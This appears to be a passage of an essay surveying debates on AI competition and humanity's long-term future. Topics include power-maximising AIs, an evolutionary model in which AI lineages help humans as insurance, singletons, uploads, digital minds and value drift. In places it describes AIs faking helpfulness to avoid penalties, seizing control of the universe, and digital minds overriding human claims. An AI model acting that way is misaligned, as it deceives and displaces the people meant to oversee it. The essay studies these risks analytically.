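Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources, and both fight or make deals as needed. They behave identically until the end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happy minds, so wanting happy minds doesn't slow the utilitarian down.

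Christiano assumed the claim only for the sake of argument. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, suggested treating it as a goal, since people would have to work to make it true, and doubted that they could. Christiano wants AI to be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it leaves people in control and lets them correct it. An AI that defers to people's wishes will also defer to their mistakes, which rivals can exploit. People may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve of copying it. Christiano replied that a user could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

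People also spend much of what they have on the present, while an AI might save everything for later. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for the AI. Suppose humans own 90% of all resources but devote only half of them to the long-term future, while an AI devotes all of its 10%. Humans then supply 82% of the resources devoted to the long term (45 out of 55). Dai objected that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value if people would, on reflection, have wanted to save more. The loss would also keep growing if people kept spending half their returns while the AI reinvested all of its own.

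### Burning a galaxy to go 1% faster

Power-maximising values violate the assumption more directly. Carlsmith imagines a rival that burns an entire new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No one who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would do this.

In a race from the same starting point, even a 1% gain in speed gets the faster side to everything first. If the slower side travels at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the faster side arrives about 110,000 years earlier over a distance of ten million light-years. A head start helps the slower side only temporarily. With a lead of a thousand years, it would stay in front for 101,000 years, roughly the time it would need to cross the Milky Way.

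Whether good agents could copy the method depends on how much fuel it takes. If it requires burning every galaxy along the way, a civilisation that kept up would have nowhere left to live. If burning one galaxy could speed up the probes going to a thousand others, a civilisation could keep up by burning only 0.1% of its galaxies. Physics may also limit the advantage, because once ordinary probes travel at more than about 99% of the speed of light, no amount of fuel can make them 1% faster. Some people Carlsmith knows are optimistic partly because they expect all serious competitors to reach about the same top speed.

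They also expect space to favour defence, so that whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it with few resources. A commenter on the talk put the chance of this at about 80%, since galaxies are far apart and an attacker would have to send vastly more resources than the defender needs. On those odds, the commenter estimated that letting power-maximisers compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. But the commenter added that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so defenders might have to build less efficient ones.

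The 20% figure seems too low if power-maximisers are faster. Defence that takes few resources still protects only the galaxies a civilisation has already reached, and a rival that always arrives first could take nearly everything without attacking anyone. The estimate holds only if the civilisation with good values moves about as fast as its rivals, or starts far enough from them to claim a large region of its own.

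It also leaves out *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical chain reaction that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The same commenter thought it about 40% likely that some agent in our universe could set it off. Few agents would want to, because it would leave nobody with any resources. But if an agent with few resources could do it, agents with good values could control nearly every galaxy and still lose them all.

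### Other ways good values could fall behind

Power-maximisers are an extreme case, and Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to pick the values that would give good agents the most trouble. Perhaps nobody will build an AI that wants growth for its own sake, but there may be a steady pressure in that direction. People who earn money to support their families sometimes come to love the money itself, and companies that put growth first tend to outgrow those that don't. If agents who value power for itself gain even a small advantage, each generation will contain more of them. The philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism already works this way.

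Good agents could also lose to rivals that aren't power-maximisers. Many people think it is wrong to lie, steal or kill even for a good cause, and a rival without those scruples has more options. This disadvantage is probably smaller than it looks, because if others could verify that an AI never breaks a promise, they would make deals with it that they would refuse to make with a known liar. But honesty helps little against an enemy with no interest in deals.

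A harder case is a winning strategy that is itself harmful. If the most productive workforce turned out to consist of digital minds in constant distress, a civilisation that copied the method to protect good values would be creating one of the things it most wanted to prevent. Carlsmith points out that the evidence people sometimes cite in reply, that free and humane societies have outcompeted cruel ones, covers about a hundred years of history, and that nobody has tried most of the political systems that might be possible.

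An AI that protects biological humans also has to guard their air, food and sunlight, and an enemy can threaten them. A rival with no such dependants can disperse, hide or move its factories at any time.

An AI that wants its values to last has another disadvantage, which is that it has to make sure each copy, colony and improved version still holds them. An AI that doesn't mind what its descendants want can skip these checks, experiment freely and send out copies widely. Empires have often founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those empires had far more influence on later history than neighbours who kept their people at home. If the same holds for AIs, agents only loosely attached to their values may take over most of the universe, and those values will keep changing as the agents spread.

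Caution is a competitive disadvantage in the same way. If a race to launch space probes begins, agents who want to spend a century thinking about what the future should contain will fall a century behind. An agent can also save time by never checking whether its methods cause suffering, even if it would have been horrified by the answer. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others, whatever their merits.

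None of these disadvantages has to be decisive. A rival might be careless but also bad at planning, or have scruples that hinder it more. Rivals may not even fall into a single ranking of competitive ability, since, as Carlsmith says, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. But the strategy-stealing assumption would have to hold against every rival that arises, and it could fail in many ways.

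### A world of power-maximisers

How much it would matter if power-maximisers won depends on what their world would contain. Carlsmith came to regret calling them "locusts", because the name makes them sound like mindless pests. To outcompete others, they would need spaceships, science and as much intelligence as they could get. They would keep learning, and their world might be as varied as a rainforest, as new strategies kept emerging to exploit old ones.

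Power-maximisers might also be conscious. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts, a world full of superintelligent power-maximisers would contain a great deal of it. If consciousness is unnecessary and uses energy, competition would remove it. Nobody knows which is right. Carlsmith is more doubtful about other goods. Missiles function well without being especially beautiful, which counts against the hope that beauty always accompanies good function, as it does in a gazelle. Power-maximisers might cooperate with anyone useful to them, but that would give them no reason to be kind to the weak, and they would still have wars.

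Carlsmith compares the likely result of unrestrained competition to wild nature today, which some people find magnificent and others appalling. But when something optimises very hard for one goal, a different goal usually suffers. Carlsmith thinks a world of unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

### Where human values came from

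Millidge thinks this pessimism ignores the history of human values. In a talk in December 2025, he argued that brutal competition among our ancestors produced love, friendship and a sense of fairness because these traits helped the creatures that had them. People who cooperate can defeat people who don't, so evolution favoured affection between allies. It also favoured anger, which makes people punish cheats, and envy, which makes them resist anyone who grows too powerful. Curiosity and play help animals to learn. Later, societies turned such drives into ideals like justice and duty, and taught them to their children. Millidge sees liberalism as a social technology of this sort, which allowed people with different beliefs to trade and work together instead of fighting.

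He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in exploiting it, which reduces its advantage. An organism that spends energy on one ability also has less for others, so none can be the best at everything. Plankton presumably have no values, so they are weak evidence about values, but they show that intense competition can support variety.

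One member of Carlsmith's audience made a similar point about markets, where companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever can pay. An AI that wanted paperclips and an AI that wanted staples could both profit from trading with each other, even if nobody in the economy was conscious.

Millidge doesn't claim that competition always leads to good values. He lists six conditions that helped it to do so among humans, and he isn't sure that AIs would meet them:

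| Condition | Why it supports human-like values | How things might differ among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The weak can unite against a bully | Gaps in ability could become enormous |
| Gains from working together | Cooperation pays better than fighting | AIs obsessed with one goal each would have less to trade than people with many interests |
| A need to prevent cheating and deception | Many moral rules exist to control cheats | AIs that can read each other's minds might not need the rules |
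| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs could remember every betrayal, which should help |
| Good communication | Large groups can reach agreements | AIs could share thoughts directly, and might merge instead of cooperating |
| Limited computing power | People follow simple rules because they can't calculate every consequence | AIs might work out exactly when cheating pays |

Several of the differences would make AIs better than humans at cooperating, and Millidge thinks they might cooperate far more than we do. But cooperation isn't the same as goodness. He compares a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" to a rough summary of the fact that thieves usually come to a bad end. Someone who could identify the exceptions wouldn't need the rule. A society of such agents might be peaceful and productive without anyone having moral values as philosophers understand them.

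The most serious objection is that human kindness developed among people of similar power, who could help or hurt each other. A commenter on the talk pointed out that humans have treated other animals very differently. Chickens can't join coalitions, punish farmers or damage their reputations, and billions of them live in cages. Humans would be in much the same position relative to superintelligent AIs. A participant who defended Millidge's argument in the discussion conceded that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans or lead to anything we would call good.

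The history of human values gives some reason to hope that AIs would treat each other decently, but much less reason to expect them to treat humans well. Millidge's suggestions reflect this. He wants developers to align as many AIs as possible, with values that overlap enough for most of them to unite against the exceptions. He also wants better brain–computer interfaces, so that humans can join the society of AIs.

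### A model in which helping humans pays

Humans might not need equal power if they had something the AIs depended on. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this possibility mathematically, treating AI systems as an evolving population. A *lineage*, such as a family of models from one company, is a set of copies with the same tendencies. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy can either use all its resources to make more copies or give up a fraction *c* of those resources to do something useful for humans. The paper calls an AI "aligned" if it behaves helpfully, whatever its motives.

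At first glance, competition should eliminate AI lineages that help humans. If AI services make humanity richer and better able to support AI, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing to help. But only the helpful lineages spend resources on helping, which puts them at a disadvantage.

In the model, helpful lineages gain an advantage from disasters. Copies in one lineage share software and hardware, so a single fault or power failure can strike them all at once. This happens with probability *p* in each cycle, and the survivors then need repairs. If humans prefer to repair copies that have helped them, helpfulness works like insurance, because a lineage gives up a little growth in normal times to avoid ruin in bad ones. Growth compounds, so one near-total loss can undo many good years, and a lineage that gives humans some help can outgrow one that gives none.

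Suppose humans offer repairs but no other rewards. They repair a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help. Let *h* be the AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it. Natural selection then favours lineages that spend this share of their activity on helping humans:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

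If the result is negative, the share is zero, and if it is more than one, the share is one. The table shows the result when disasters strike in 2% of cycles, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and AIs can't repair themselves at all.

| How accurately humans direct repairs (*s*) | Share of AI activity that helps humans |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even with perfect judgement, the share reaches only 20%, because disasters are too rare for more insurance to be worthwhile. Self-repair would reduce it further, to about 10% if AIs could do a tenth of what humans can do for them, and to zero if they could do about a fifth. Humans could do better by also rewarding helpful AIs in normal times. If those rewards made up for what AIs lose by helping, selection would favour lineages that helped all the time.

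A small share of helpful activity may not be enough to keep humans alive. Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI activity reduces human population growth, for reasons they don't model, and that AIs' influence grows as they become more numerous. If a unit of unhelpful activity does as much harm as a unit of helpful activity does good, and their influence can grow without limit, then at least half of all AI activity must help humans. No row in the table reaches that level. As long as the AIs can outgrow humans without human help, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero, even though evolution still favours some helpfulness.

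The arrangement can also break down over time. AIs might do better by investing in self-repair, and once that investment becomes productive enough, the favoured share of helpful activity drops abruptly to zero. A growing AI population could also overwhelm human repair crews, leaving each copy with too little help to make good behaviour worthwhile. Humans may also stop doing their part, because people who leave others to work out which AIs deserve help still get most of the benefits.

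Chance can decide the outcome. In one pair of simulations that began in the same state, disasters struck the AIs five times in the first human generation of one run and once in the other. The five disasters slowed the AIs long enough for humans to grow and become more useful to them, and both populations kept growing. With only one disaster, the AIs expanded too quickly and humans declined towards zero. Humans came out ahead in 52% of 1,000 simulations from that starting point.

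Punishing unhelpful AIs can favour helpful ones, but only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too harsh. Regulators sometimes punish helpful AIs by mistake, so a very harsh penalty makes it worthwhile for an AI to fake good behaviour. In one example, genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's copies. The benefit of punishment can also fade once regulation ends. If people then help all AIs equally and helping uses 5% of resources per cycle, the ratio of always-helpful AIs to selfish ones falls to about 8% of its earlier level after 50 cycles, or one human generation in the model.

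The model's most reassuring result is that AIs can't drive humanity to extinction if they can't recover from a disaster without human help, because their own numbers collapse as the human population falls. This gives humans a reason to keep control of chip factories and power stations for as long as they can.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight, and Lo and Zhao describe them as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model treats people's willingness to check on AIs as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over human generations. Real societies could pay inspectors out of taxes within a year, so the free-riding problem looks easier to solve than the model implies. The insurance effect also assumes that copies within a lineage act independently. If they all made the same choice at once, a lineage could not protect itself by having some copies help while the others multiplied.

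### Restraining the competition

If agents with good values can't win an open contest, they could try to limit it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require this, at least against power-maximisers. A world government or a lasting treaty might ban the creation of such agents, or limit how fast anyone can reproduce, arm or colonise space. A singleton with good values could do the same without negotiating. If power-maximisers are the main danger, the ban could cover only them, and everyone else could keep their different values and go on competing in ordinary ways.

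But even a narrow ban would require someone with the power to find and stop every violation indefinitely. That power would be ideal for a tyrant. Carlsmith compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Authorities might destroy harmless newcomers because they could one day become strong. Even without tyranny, a protected regime could grow stagnant and incompetent by keeping out anyone with a better method. People who support central control usually imagine the version they would like best, and may get a much worse one.

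How much risk of tyranny to accept depends on how bad competition would be. Suppose unrestrained competition would lose 20% of the future's value, as the commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated, and restraint would either work perfectly or end in a worthless tyranny. Restraint would then be worth trying only if the chance of tyranny were below 20%. If competition would lose 90%, restraint would be worth trying even with an 80% chance of tyranny. Nobody knows either number, so there is a strong case for starting with reversible measures, such as a temporary ban on launching probes beyond the solar system while researchers study whether defenders would have the advantage in space.

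Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that permanent restraint is impossible, because no singleton could stay united or keep its values. A ruling system changes the world until its ideals no longer fit. The essay's example is liberty, which seemed clear to eighteenth-century Americans and is now much more ambiguous. A large system also needs specialised parts, and these develop interests of their own, as armies and intelligence agencies do. An outside enemy can keep the parts together, but a singleton has none, so its factions go to war with each other and lose every value that doesn't help them win.

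The essay also cites mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, spent years looking for a design for an AI that could prove it would keep its own goals, and didn't find one. But a system can be reliable without being able to prove that it is. Evidence from human governments is less relevant to AIs that can copy themselves exactly and inspect each other's thoughts.

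Part of Palladium's argument still holds despite these replies. A civilisation spread across many stars couldn't act as a single mind, since a message to even the nearest star system takes more than four years. Its distant parts would have to make their own decisions, and some might start to put their own growth first. Millidge compares this to cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense. But a body can survive without preventing every mutation, as long as it catches most tumours early. A singleton or treaty might likewise last for a very long time despite some rebellion and disagreement, though a rebellion that nobody caught could spread across galaxies.

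Palladium argues that the failure of singletons is reassuring because, if the process of struggle and selection that created us is itself good, people have less reason to fear what it will create next. Carlsmith would answer that this process also produced war and enormous suffering, and that people can value what evolution gave them without trusting it to continue in the same direction.

Restraint could also fail if an alien civilisation that never limited its own competition overwhelmed one that did. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. A more immediate difficulty is that any limits on expansion would have to be in force before the first probes left. A radio message could eventually overtake a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light, but it would work only if the probe obeyed it.

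## Whether uploads, enhanced people and digital successors would count

Even a civilisation that controls its rivals may not stay human. People could enhance their own brains or engineer their children's genes. They could become uploads, which are digital copies of human brains, or leave the future to digital minds that never had a human original. This could happen even if no AI disobeyed anyone. Whether people alive today have reason to welcome the result depends on what would survive the change and how much they care about what would not.

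### Human nature without its constraints

In 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with all the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, let them multiply and repeated the process. The RNA no longer needed to produce a protein coat, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

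Fish in dark caves lose their eyes over thousands of years, because eyes use energy and no longer help. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the researcher Kaj Sotala warns that people could lose traits in a similar way. He thinks humans still tell stories, enjoy company and live as separate individuals because certain limits on human life have remained in place.

Technology could remove many of those limits. If people could connect their brains directly, groups that merged their thoughts might outperform anyone who stayed separate, until it made little sense to speak of different people. If people could edit their desires, someone having a bad day might make themselves a little happier, keep doing so, and end up in permanent bliss, doing almost nothing.

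Sotala also borrows two scenarios from Bostrom. In one, people buy arithmetic from outside programs, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. They cut away the parts of the brain they no longer use until no conscious experience is left. In the other, people can copy uploaded minds, and the minds that earn enough to pay for more hardware multiply. These minds might do nothing but repetitive work, with no time for humour, love or games.

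Each step could be voluntary, but people who refused would have to compete with those who accepted. Sotala expects every attempt to prevent this, including a singleton, to fail.

Spiegelman's RNA experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because it rewarded only fast copying, while an economy rewards many abilities. One reader of the essay pointed out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction from the RNA. That is some comfort, although human brains stayed much the same during that time. Some losses might also be welcome. The list of human universals that Sotala quotes includes music and empathy, but also envy and childhood fears. People might happily give up some of these if they could choose which, but competition would determine what was lost, whatever they preferred.

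*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* also raises the worry that selection would make enhanced people less and less human. It concludes that preventing extinction is less overwhelmingly important than it first seems, because many of the post-human futures this would make possible have little value.

### Human minds with superhuman power

An accurate upload would at least start out with its original's values, so some people hope to avoid the alignment problem by uploading humans before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, argues in *3. Uploading* that this is backwards. An upload would have human desires, but like Stalin, it could have them without caring what other humans want. Societies need locks and police because most people often put themselves first, whereas a fully aligned agent would protect itself only so that it could keep helping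 others.

Uploads could also run faster than brains, back themselves up, make copies and improve themselves. Laws keep people in order when their abilities are roughly equal. If you uploaded early and raised your IQ to 1,000, but someone with Stalin's morals reached 10,000, you would be at that person's mercy, and torture and mind control would work better in a virtual world than in the physical one. Such a ruler wouldn't settle for virtual palaces, because dictators want power over other people and can't safely retire. Dearnaley therefore wants aligned AI first, to run a legal system at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. He would also give each original person a single vote, shared among all their copies.

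A reader replied that researchers with full access to an uploaded brain could edit and monitor it, and might make it more trustworthy than an unfamiliar neural network. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something close to a person. The researchers would also have to know which values to give the upload and how to check that they had succeeded, which is most of the alignment problem.

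Millidge raised a parallel worry in November 2025 about genetically engineered people. Some hope that a generation of engineered geniuses could solve alignment. If each cost $100,000 to produce, $1 trillion a year would pay for ten million of them, about the number of babies born in China each year. Millidge thinks such people would take at least 40 to 50 years to transform the world. By then everyone else would depend on their decisions, so they would have to be aligned as well.

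He expects that to be harder than aligning AI. Engineers can copy an AI, return it to an earlier state, inspect its internal activity and test it in thousands of simulated situations. They can do almost none of this with a person, and it takes about twenty years to find out how a genetic change affects someone's adult character. People also differ, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the next.

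A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that any culture our biological descendants invent will stay within the range of what human minds can come up with, while digital minds could vary far more. Millidge would answer that the morals people most want to pass on come mainly from culture, and that AIs can learn them from text. But an AI could learn what people consider kind without being kind, whereas most humans have at least some inborn sympathy to build on. This is a reason to trust ordinary people more than unfamiliar AIs, though it is weaker for people who have edited their brains or genes.

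### How digital minds could get more from the same resources

Digital minds could also have claims of their own, and very strong ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe nine ways in which digital minds might qualify:

| Advantage | How it could work |
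|---|---|
| Reproduction | Copying a mind is quick, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans |
| Cost of living | Digital minds need no food, medicine or physical housing |
| Speed | A mind could live through thousands of years in one calendar year |
| Balance of pleasure and pain | Designers could remove boredom and most suffering |
| Range of pleasure | Some minds might feel bliss that no human brain can produce |
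| Easily satisfied preferences | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Strong preferences | A mind might want things more intensely than people do |
| Other goods | Digital minds could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements |
| Size | The most efficient size for a mind is unlikely to be exactly that of a human brain |

If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Running those minds faster might not raise this ratio much, because faster minds need more hardware. But an existing mind could use extra wealth to run faster and experience more life in the same time, which matters to people who think morality is about helping existing beings rather than creating new ones.

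Evolution may also have made human pain stronger than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers could make minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human pain.

Not everyone will accept all nine. Many philosophers would deny that the mind that wants fourteen stars has a good life just because its wish came true. But almost any theory on which digital minds matter morally leaves at least one route open. The weakest point is the assumption that digital minds can matter at all. Most people would say that depends on whether they can be conscious.

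If digital minds do matter, ordinary ideas of fairness could ruin humans. If a government paid every citizen the same basic income, each payment would shrink as digital citizens multiplied, towards the amount a digital mind needs to survive. A human couldn't live on that amount. Equal votes would soon give digital minds control of the government as well.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking which rules people would accept if humans had the same powers as digital minds. If someone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, most societies would limit how many children a person could have. Such limits might therefore be fair for digital minds.

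They also compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be much larger than today's wealth. Both sides would do far better with this division than with a coin toss between the first two.

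Such a bargain would be hard to keep, since humans couldn't enforce it against digital minds that outnumbered and outpaced them. One possible solution is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. Giving them preferences that protect humans seems less objectionable than engineering a child's desires, which many people would oppose. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences.

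### Why minds that share our values might replace us

Digital minds might break the bargain even if they had exactly our values. People generally want others to live well, but they also dislike waste. If a small group of humans each needed a trillion dollars to have a decent life, few people would want to kill them, but many might think it better for the group to have no more children, so that the money could go to people who needed far less. If digital minds needed few enough resources to be happy, they would see biological humans the same way.

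Because human values are often partial, a perfect copy of one can favour different people from the original. Someone who puts family first wants their own family to do well, but an upload with the same value would put its own family first, and that family might be digital.

Humans might willingly hand over the power to do this. Customers may prefer digital friends that have their own wishes, including for freedom, because a companion designed to obey seems fake. Bereaved people may want faithful copies of dead relatives, and people who upload themselves will expect to keep their rights. Once many citizens think of digital minds as people, they will see denying those minds wages or votes as slavery. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad in 2025 predicted that, within a decade of the first digital minds, about a third of the public would favour giving them civil rights.

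Digital minds with human values might spare us for several reasons. People look after their grandparents and pay to protect rare animals without asking whether the money could produce more happiness elsewhere. Most also respect the property rights of people who use their property badly. Humans and digital minds could also govern themselves separately, with humans keeping the Earth and digital minds settling everywhere else.

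These reasons would be weakest while both groups still depended on the same planet, when sparing humans would require the greatest sacrifice. Humans therefore have good reason to settle the terms of coexistence before creating many digital minds that want to run their own lives.

### Value drift

The values of digital minds could also change after people create them. But human values change too, and Hanson thinks this undermines much of the fear of AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human cultures can differ enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace is likely to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

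At fifty times today's rate, an eighty-year life would see as much cultural change as 4,000 years at the current rate. For comparison, Aristotle lived less than 2,400 years ago. If Hanson is right, people could live to see their own descendants hold most of the power and have values they find appalling, even if nobody ever built an AI.

Hanson also regards AIs as descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he compares AIs, which would spread through the space of possible minds, to people who might one day spread through outer space. He sees no more reason to be hostile to the AIs than to the space settlers before either exists.

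Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) makes a related objection to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. By his account, they argue that nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that happy minds are rare, so a future run by AIs will contain little of value. Hanson replies that the same argument would apply to any descendants shaped by training or natural selection, including human ones. He suspects that joy is common, that training gives some evidence of what a mind will want, and that people could keep influencing AIs for a long time.

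This is a fair objection to the claim that we can predict nothing about trained minds, but it doesn't show that AIs would differ from us no more than our grandchildren will. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* objects that Hanson and his opponents both talk as if AIs must be either fully our descendants or not at all. Successors could carry on what we are, including our culture, to different degrees. A grandchild has a human brain and a human upbringing, while an AI trained on human writing has only part of that inheritance.

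Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, applies value drift to alignment. He argues that values will keep changing wherever minds vary and some variants spread faster, unless something powerful prevents it. Humans might survive in a small pocket of a civilisation that had long since stopped sharing their values. Alignment would then only have delayed the loss of the wider universe. The delay could still be very valuable, but less so than saving the entire long-run future.

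A critic replied that values can't drift far against the will of whoever controls the computers and the weapons. Suppose a few aligned AIs hold nearly all the power and keep their goals fixed. People could go on arguing and inventing new ways of life, but the AIs would step in if this led to changes they weren't meant to allow. Barnett's argument makes an exception for a strong opposing force, and these AIs would be one. So whether alignment prevents the loss or only delays it depends on whether AIs can keep their goals fixed and hold off competitors.

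If uploads, enhanced people and digital successors can count, alignment becomes more important because its results will last. Its mistakes will also last, unless people aim for values they would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* uses the ancient Greeks to examine how much control over the future is reasonable. We are glad that they didn't make our values more like theirs, but this shows little because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made our values more like theirs. If good arguments could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have defeated his own deeper values by making slavery permanent.

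Hanson, however, thinks that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and we might be equally horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith thinks this seems like a reason for more control over the future, though he is uneasy about exercising it. People could try to block changes that come from manipulation or competition and permit those that come from honest argument. These would often be hard to tell apart, but if nobody tries, competition will determine how values change.

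### Does a utilitarian need alignment?

All this assumes that it would be bad for AIs to have different values from ours. Barnett argues that total utilitarians have little reason to think so, because they care only about the total amount of wellbeing, not whose it is. AIs would presumably try to satisfy their own preferences, whether or not those resembled ours, and might enjoy succeeding. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral.

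The conclusion fails if aligned AIs would be more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious, or to fill the universe with happy minds. Barnett doubts both. He doesn't expect consciousness to be rare among complex minds, because it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as some people enjoy owning expensive watches.

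Most humans aren't utilitarians. In 2019, the median American household spent about 3% of its money on gifts and charity. Many people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. AIs that learned moral ideas from human writing without acquiring all our attachments might produce more wellbeing than we would.

One critic doubts that the octopus tells us much about AI. In animals, the same brain has to learn and act, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to guide its learning. In today's AI systems, a separate training procedure adjusts the network, which never receives the reward as an input it could feel. The critic guessed there was about a 20% chance that a difference like this makes feelings unnecessary for AIs.

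The same critic offered a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold 1,000 of them, and yours is one of the 1,000. An AI aligned with humanity gives your values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number *S* of the million, chosen at random, and weights them equally. The chance that yours are included is *S* in a million, and if they are, their weight is 1/*S*. Their expected weight is therefore one in a million whatever *S* is, so alignment is a thousand times better by your standards.

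The result depends heavily on the assumption that an unaligned AI's values would be random. If training on human writing meant that half of its values came from the human 1,000, the expected weight of yours would rise to about 1/2,000, and alignment would be only twice as good. So the critic and Barnett disagree mainly about how human an unaligned AI's values would be.

Another critic argued that most of the value would come from minds created on purpose to have wonderful lives, rather than from minds that happened to enjoy their work. If such minds produced 1,000 times as much wellbeing from the same resources, altruists who spent 1% of all resources on them would create about ten times as much wellbeing as the other 99% would. Shulman and Bostrom's list makes a gap of this size believable. A utilitarian would then care most about how many powerful agents value wellbeing for its own sake,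 and a small difference between humans and AIs in that respect could outweigh everything else.

Keeping humans in charge also lets people hand the universe over to AIs later, if they decide that AIs would make better use of it. AIs that had seized it would be unlikely to give it back. Barnett answered that this option helps only if humanity would choose well, and that today's humans will be replaced by their own children anyway.

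Even Barnett supports alignment work, partly because aligned AI would be much better for people who are alive now. Some people also want the human species to continue for its own sake. Barnett calls that discrimination by species, but people can be loyal to their own family without believing that it deserves more happiness than other families, and loyalty to the species could work the same way.

### What a successor would need

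In 2015, according to Business Insider, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander can imagine agreeing with Page if the future is a galaxy of robots and cyborgs who make art we can't follow, argue about politics and remember humans fondly, and with Musk if it is a cloud of unconscious machines that turns everything into paperclips. He expects reality to fall somewhere in between.

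Alexander would want successors to be conscious, and thinks the future might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared forever. He would be happier if they were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind. He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any powerful AI would study physics, because physics is useful, but music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and a ruthless optimiser might have none.

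Unlike Kurzweil, Alexander doesn't expect people to secure these traits by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks that by the time anyone could merge a brain with an AI, the AI would perform better without the brain.

Even the best successors shouldn't take over by force. Alexander thinks even Page would side with humanity if a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens came to kill everyone and take the Earth. Taking that side only requires believing that the aliens have no right to kill people, not that humans are superior.

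Individuality looks like the least essential item on this list, since a single enormous mind might have a rich and happy life. Hanson's standard is instead adaptiveness. In an interview published as Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilisations robust. Successors need to be adaptive, because they would preserve nothing if they died out, but adaptiveness isn't enough, since bacteria have it too.

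### Three imaginary futures

Three cases show how far these views diverge. In a *gradual upload*, a woman replaces her brain with electronics a few cells at a time over several years, and says throughout that she feels like herself. In an *unconscious civilisation*, machines fill the galaxy with factories and laboratories, but nothing there has experiences. In a future of *indifferent successors*, vast numbers of digital minds live happily and don't care what happens to humans.

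| What someone cares about | Gradual upload | Unconscious civilisation | Indifferent successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | Good | Worthless | Excellent, even if humans disappear |
| Total satisfaction of preferences | Good | Possibly excellent | Excellent |
| People alive now | Good if she survives as herself | Bad if it displaces them | Bad if it displaces them |
| Keeping human nature | Good until she starts to edit herself | Worthless | Mostly a loss |
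| Adaptiveness | Good | Good if it lasts | Good if they last |
| Alexander's criteria | Good | Worthless | Good if they don't use force |

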